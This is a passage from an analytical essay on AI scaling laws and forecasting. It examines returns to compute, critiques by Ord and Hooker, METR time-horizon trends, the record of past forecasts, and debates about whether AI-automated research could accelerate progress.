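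The shares in the right-hand column probably overstate compute's contribution. Chess programmers improved their algorithms over the same decades in which their computers got faster, so a line fitted to computing power alone also captures the effect of better algorithms. In Hippke's tests of Stockfish, which varied the hardware and the program separately, hardware accounted for between a quarter and a half of the progress. Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation by citing experiments, such as NOAA's tests of whether longer calculations improve forecasts. Those experiments show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical trend it explains.

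The protein and oil figures are the least reliable. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to work out the compute. The oil figure comes from a single company, BP, whose computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points for each tenfold increase, that growth alone should have raised BP's drilling success rate by 228 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate makes sense only because Thompson and colleagues also find that the success rate for a given amount of computing power fell by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. Because these two large trends offset each other, a small error in the estimate of one changes the estimate of the other a great deal.

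### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord makes a similar argument about language models in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th power, and the amount of data as the 11th. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely involve powers higher than 3.

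In Kaplan and colleagues' main graph, the loss halved from 6 to 3 while compute grew a millionfold, to just under 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the same law, a second halving would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under half of GPT-4's estimated compute. A third would take 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 400,000 times GPT-4's. Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that by then it is probably "game over". Even the second halving may be impossible, because the loss may have a floor as high as the one in the Chinchilla formula.

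Ord concludes that scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". In his view, better algorithms do not change this, because they cut the compute needed to about a third each year without changing the exponent. The claim about the exponent is too strong, since Chen and colleagues measured a slightly better exponent for their redesigned transformer, and the advantage of transformers over the older LSTMs also grows with compute.

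His exponents also depend on how he measures accuracy. If we first subtract the floor, halving the remainder takes about 47 times as much compute under the corrected Chinchilla formula, instead of a million times. Neither measure is obviously right, and switching between them doesn't change what any particular model costs, so the exponent alone can't show that scaling is a bad investment.

### Small models that beat large ones

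In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (Hooker, 2025), the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticizes the reliance on scale, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models and found that such wins by smaller models had become systematic. Her earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), questioned whether bigger is always better when discussing rules that single out models by their training compute.

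Her examples show that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama-3 used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. It also came out later and benefited from better methods and data. Among models trained with the same methods and data, larger ones still perform better, as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 does compared with the 8-billion one.

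Hooker's evidence matters more for the value of scale. If a much cheaper model can match a large one within a year or two, the large model's developer has only that long to earn back the cost of training it.

### GPT-4.5

By late 2024 people were arguing about whether scaling up pretraining still brought any gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was looking for the next thing. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him but calls it premature to declare model scaling dead. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to longer reasoning instead.

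OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that February as a "research preview". In its announcement, the company described two complementary ways of improving models, unsupervised learning (here, pretraining) and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was a product of pretraining, whereas o1, which OpenAI had already released, was a product of reasoning. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 less by public benchmarks than by its loss on private text, such as the company's own code, because test questions had leaked into training data.

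By that measure GPT-4.5 was a success. Faisal gives its loss as about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 two years earlier, so loss fell by about 0.017 a year, not far from the 0.022 that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's models up to early 2026. OpenAI's curve leaves out compute, so it can't show whether GPT-4.5 also met a forecast based on its training compute.

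Two months later OpenAI released o3. Its loss was hardly better than GPT-4o's, but it scores 149 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, thirty times its price for GPT-4o. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July, and pointed users to the cheaper GPT-4.1.

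GPT-4.5 is therefore poor evidence that pretraining had stopped working. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which is more than a year's progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, though on a slightly different index. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had raised scores by more than twice as much with almost no change in loss, so extra pretraining was the worse use of compute in 2025.

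Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 also understates the value of pretraining, because only o3 went through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might have beaten o3, though it would probably have been very expensive to run.

### Had scaling ended?

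Some people who said that scaling had ended were talking about how much compute developers were using, not whether more would help. Ord, for example, wrote in *How well does RL scale?* (2025) that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled. gw blames OpenAI's flat stretch on a failure to scale up, and cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research.

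OpenAI's loss then fell to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 13% below GPT-4.5's. Raschka sees this as support for his long-standing view that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring". The fall does refute any claim in 2025 that loss had reached a practical limit. It is weaker evidence about the returns to compute, because better methods may have caused much of it.

Twelve days before OpenAI published its curve, Stanford's AI100 project, which has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, released its third report. Hooker was one of the panel's twelve members. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says the approach is now running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next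 phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

If a shortage of data were already holding back pretraining, we would expect the loss to fall more slowly, but OpenAI's has fallen faster. The panel could still reply that smarter algorithms made up for the shortage, as it expected them to. Loss curves can't settle its separate complaint about cost. The panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" after finding no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

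In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, but that more compute for pretraining still helps. This view fits both GPT-4.5 and the later fall in loss better than the claim that scaling is over does.

### When a small gain is worth a lot

Ord counters his own argument about poor returns by suggesting that a model's financial value might rise much faster than its accuracy. If value also grew faster than cost, each extra dollar would earn more than the last, and a few companies would each invest as much as they could. He thinks Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were impressed by scaling laws because training runs could still grow thousands of times larger before a big company ran out of money, and the possible benefits were enormous.

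A small technical gain could be worth a lot on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰, as with an answer that must be right in every token.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task completed half the time | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps | 7.5 |
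| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 1.1 |

An improvement of less than two percentage points per step turns a task that the model usually fails into one that it usually completes.

The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Ord has proposed a similar model for AI agents, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* describes as a constant rate of failure for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80% of 19-minute ones. Recovery can matter as much as reliability, since a model that gets 98% of steps right but repairs 95% of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

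Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.9% means making a twentieth as many mistakes, which may take much more compute. If mistakes fell only as fast as the reducible loss does under the corrected Chinchilla formula, it would take about 17 million times as much. Mistakes on a particular kind of task may well fall much faster than that, especially with reinforcement learning, but the argument from long tasks depends on their doing so.

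The value of the more reliable model also depends on whether someone can easily check the result. With an automatic check, a user can rerun the 98% model until it succeeds, which takes 7.5 attempts on average. The 99.9% model is then worth at most about seven times as much per attempt, unless time is short or a failed attempt does damage. Without a check, the user of the 98% model has to find the one good result among seven or eight, which may take as much work as doing the task by hand.

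## What do scaling trends imply for forecasts of AI progress?

A forecaster who uses compute to predict when AI will be able to do something has to link several estimates. Spending buys compute, and better methods increase the effective amount of it. More effective compute lowers the loss, a lower loss brings new abilities, and those abilities have some effect on the world.

Researchers have tested some steps in these forecasts much better than others. Marin's public forecasts tested the step from compute to loss, for a fixed training recipe and a 300-fold range of compute. Loss can be used to predict ability on many familiar benchmarks, but not an ability that no model has yet. Forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress rest only on trends, which investors and researchers can change. Nobody has a tested formula for predicting economic effects from ability.

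Errors in a forecast's inputs multiply. Suppose a forecaster estimates future spending, the compute a dollar will buy, the efficiency of future methods and the effective compute that a milestone requires. If all four estimates are too optimistic by a factor of three, the forecast is off by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is typically about a factor of nine.

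The effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and an 81-fold error moves the date by less than two years. If effective compute only doubles each year, the same error moves the date by more than six years.

### Forecasts from brains and from text

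Moravec had compared the speed of computers with that of brains. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

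Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a network of roughly brain-like size and used scaling laws to estimate the training data it would need. After adding forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, she got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

GPT-4 used about 20 times as much training compute as the lowest biological anchor and did not transform the economy, so that anchor was too low unless adjusted upward. The higher anchors are hard to test until someone trains a model with that much compute. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the biological anchors are almost useless for estimating how much compute AI needs.

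Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. In the model, partial automation speeds up research and attracts investment, so progress accelerates. Without that acceleration, the transition would take four years if full automation required 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation and effective compute grew tenfold a year. Davidson's median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5. Like Cotra, he had to assume how much compute full automation requires.

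In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate this requirement from loss. Reducible loss measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge trying to tell human text from a model's. The judge needs evidence totalling ln 10, or 2.3, to reach odds of 10 to 1. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.21, so 11 tokens are enough. If the judge needed 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably write such a paper about as well as a person.

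Extending the corrected formula gives the compute required. This figure depends heavily on how much less human judges notice than a perfect judge would.

| Evidence the judge notices | Training compute for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| all of it | about 10³⁹ FLOP |
| a tenth | about 10³⁴ FLOP |
| a hundredth | about 10²⁸ FLOP |

Barnett and Besiroglu treated their result as an upper bound, since a model might do the work without imitating people so closely. The bound is useful only if we know roughly how perceptive the judge is, which we can't learn from scaling laws.

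### Time horizons

Many forecasters now extrapolate a measure of ability directly, such as METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling times in days.

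| Models released | Original tasks | Updated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first figure in the right-hand column still uses the old estimates for the earliest models. The long-run average hardly changed, but the recent trend is more than twice as fast.

The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks listed as taking eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. By early 2026, too few hard tasks were left to measure the best models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, almost as many as separate 12 hours from a working month of 167 hours.

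*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also have distorted the trend.

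Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023, so some of the later acceleration may come from passing through this easier range. That can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon also grew quickly above 30 minutes. It went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5 in nine months, a doubling time of under four months.

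In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported new evaluations for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

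### What if compute grows more slowly?

A straight line over time need not reflect returns to compute, because methods improve over the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate the two. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and that algorithms improve according to

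dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant β captures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ captures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. When all compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress therefore slows in proportion, and so does the growth of the horizon. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months.

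Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Models within each family use nearly the same methods and differ only in compute. The horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. They estimated most of these horizons from benchmark scores, and the curve levelled off somewhat at the top.

With that exponent, a fourfold annual increase in compute would double the horizon about every 13 months if methods stayed the same. The seven-month trend implies that methods also became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The 95% range for that figure is about 2 to 37, so it is very uncertain how much of the trend came from compute and how much from better methods.

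Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model projects a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If the returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling-off may indicate, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

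The recent acceleration casts doubt on this forecast. With an exponent of 0.454, a doubling time of 89 days requires effective compute to grow more than 500-fold a year. Nothing suggests that training compute grew nearly that fast, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests it did not. Reinforcement learning probably lengthened horizons by much more than the pretraining comparison predicts. The forecast's warning about slower compute growth may still be right, but its dates are outdated. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach one month in early 2027 with 89-day doublings, in spring 2028 with seven-month doublings, and in mid-2030 with fourteen-month doublings.

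### How past forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several benchmarks. Their forecasts for June 2022 were much too low on MATH, a set of competition problems, and somewhat too low on MMLU. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored newer predictions, including his own from August 2025.

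| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 57% | 68% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
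| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These errors are mostly about timing, so they don't count against scaling laws. The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on technical text. Minerva scored about 34% with one answer per problem and 50% with a majority vote over many answers. A perfect forecast of PaLM's pretraining loss would not have accounted for the extra training or the voting.

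Todd attributes his errors partly to assuming that the faster trend since 2024 might not last. He also misread percentages. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can become high ones surprisingly soon. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026.

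Cotra's forecast for 2026 also became outdated within weeks. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February, she called her forecast much too conservative.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that described an extremely fast takeoff, instead overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. But Todd notes that even *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was too low: $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

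### Do smooth returns rule out sudden change?

Sudden technical change is uncommon, but it happens. In 2020 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts published a survey of 37 historical trends. They found ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the atomic bomb, which greatly increased the explosive power of a given weight of material. The researchers had looked for trends where they suspected jumps, so their results don't show what share of technologies change suddenly.

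AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows how performance can jump over time even when returns to compute are smooth. After AlphaGo beat the European champion in late 2015, DeepMind rated its single-machine version at about 2,890 Elo points, compared with about 1,930 for Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs. A version of AlphaGo with 22 times as many graphics processors was rated 3,140, only 250 points higher, or about 56 points per doubling of processors. At that rate, closing the 960-point gap between Crazy Stone and single-machine AlphaGo would have taken about 17 doublings. Most of the jump came from neural networks trained on human games and self-play rather than from faster search, so someone who had measured the returns to search in Crazy Stone would not have foreseen it.

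Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued since 2018 that advanced AI will probably arrive gradually. He expects that before anyone builds an AI that can transform research, others will build slightly worse ones that are already valuable and attract heavy investment. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period, which would itself be extremely fast growth, before it first doubles within a single year.

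Yudkowsky disagreed when the two debated in 2021. He expected some crucial abilities to cross a threshold quickly, much as human abilities surpassed those of other apes after fairly modest changes to the brain. He also thought that regulation and slow adoption could keep economic growth normal until shortly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, in which case smooth economic growth would give little warning.

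Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding bets that would test their disagreement, but they did give different odds on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's estimate by at least two to one, which is fairly weak evidence about their wider disagreement. A DeepMind system had also come within one point of gold a year earlier, so there was some warning.

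Larger training runs have not brought obvious leaps in horizon length either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, they grew somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps.

People can also disagree about what counts as a jump, because AI capability has no agreed unit, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026). It is easier to ask how much warning people had before AI could do a particular job. Smooth returns make warning more likely if the job depends on many abilities that improve together, and less likely if it depends on one missing skill.

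### When AI does the research

If AI starts to do AI research, progress could speed up sharply while the returns to compute stay the same. Suppose a model gains ten points on an index for every tenfold increase in effective compute. With fixed hardware and methods that become 3.5 times as efficient each year, it gains about five points a year. If AI then doubles the pace of research, methods become 12 times as efficient each year and the model gains about eleven points. On a graph of score against effective compute, the results from both years lie on the same straight line.

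Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that algorithms have recently improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, and suggests that automated researchers could achieve more than five orders of magnitude in one year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome the diminishing returns to that research.

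Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this possibility, because it assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. An appendix adds researchers, L, to the equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

where α is the importance of researchers relative to experiments. If compute stays fixed and AI supplies research labour that grows as A^k, growth accelerates without new hardware only when

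k × α × λ/β > 1

They cite rough estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. If better algorithms only let a company run proportionally more AI researchers, k is 1 and the product of the three is 0.64, so progress gradually slows. If better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, k may be higher, but it must exceed about 1.6 for progress to accelerate. All three numbers are very uncertain, and small changes in them can switch the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion.

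Even if AI speeds up AI research, each new generation of AI will take time to train. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations quickly approaches zero. If each generation doubled research ability but took at least six weeks to train, ability would grow at most about 400-fold in a year, which is enormous but no faster than exponential growth.

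There is now some evidence that better AI models have begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Success on this task is easy to measure, which makes it better suited to AI than choosing what to research.

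According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded in its larger assessment of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

This estimate changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its model predicts effective compute and then estimates how much of it an AI needs to take over coding. At first the group set this requirement using METR's time horizons, which involved a good deal of judgment. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. With his assumed doubling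 time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a probability below 4%. They now all expect an AI that can replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027. But a model that gave the new estimate such a low probability may also be wrong about the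 future, and they could not determine why it had failed.

In September, the writer Ramez Naam had argued against an imminent explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple version of his argument, each improvement leads to another 10% to 20% as large, so the total gain is only 11% to 25% more than the first improvement. He also expects ideas to become harder to find, and points out that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources.

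CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, published a similar argument based on chess. If the rate at which a machine improves itself rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth. But nobody knows whether designing AI has returns similar to those of searching for chess moves.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) later compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those in real work, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, an extrapolation from capability scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

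The comparison probably exaggerates how much METR's tests differ from real work, because METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure. If the measured 80% horizon was near three hours in April, it would have had to double about three times in five months to reach 26.7 hours. Comparing the same models instead of the extrapolated frontier reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Even so, models do far worse on ordinary research work than on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a forecast that treats the two as equal will predict automated research too early.

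In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts more of the case for acceleration but divides it into three stages. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more research despite limited compute for experiments, and the research must produce better models. He finds METR's report strong evidence for the first. A twofold speed-up also rules out the view that a shortage of compute would stop AI labour from helping at all, but it doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to matter later, particularly if many of the best new methods work only in larger training runs.
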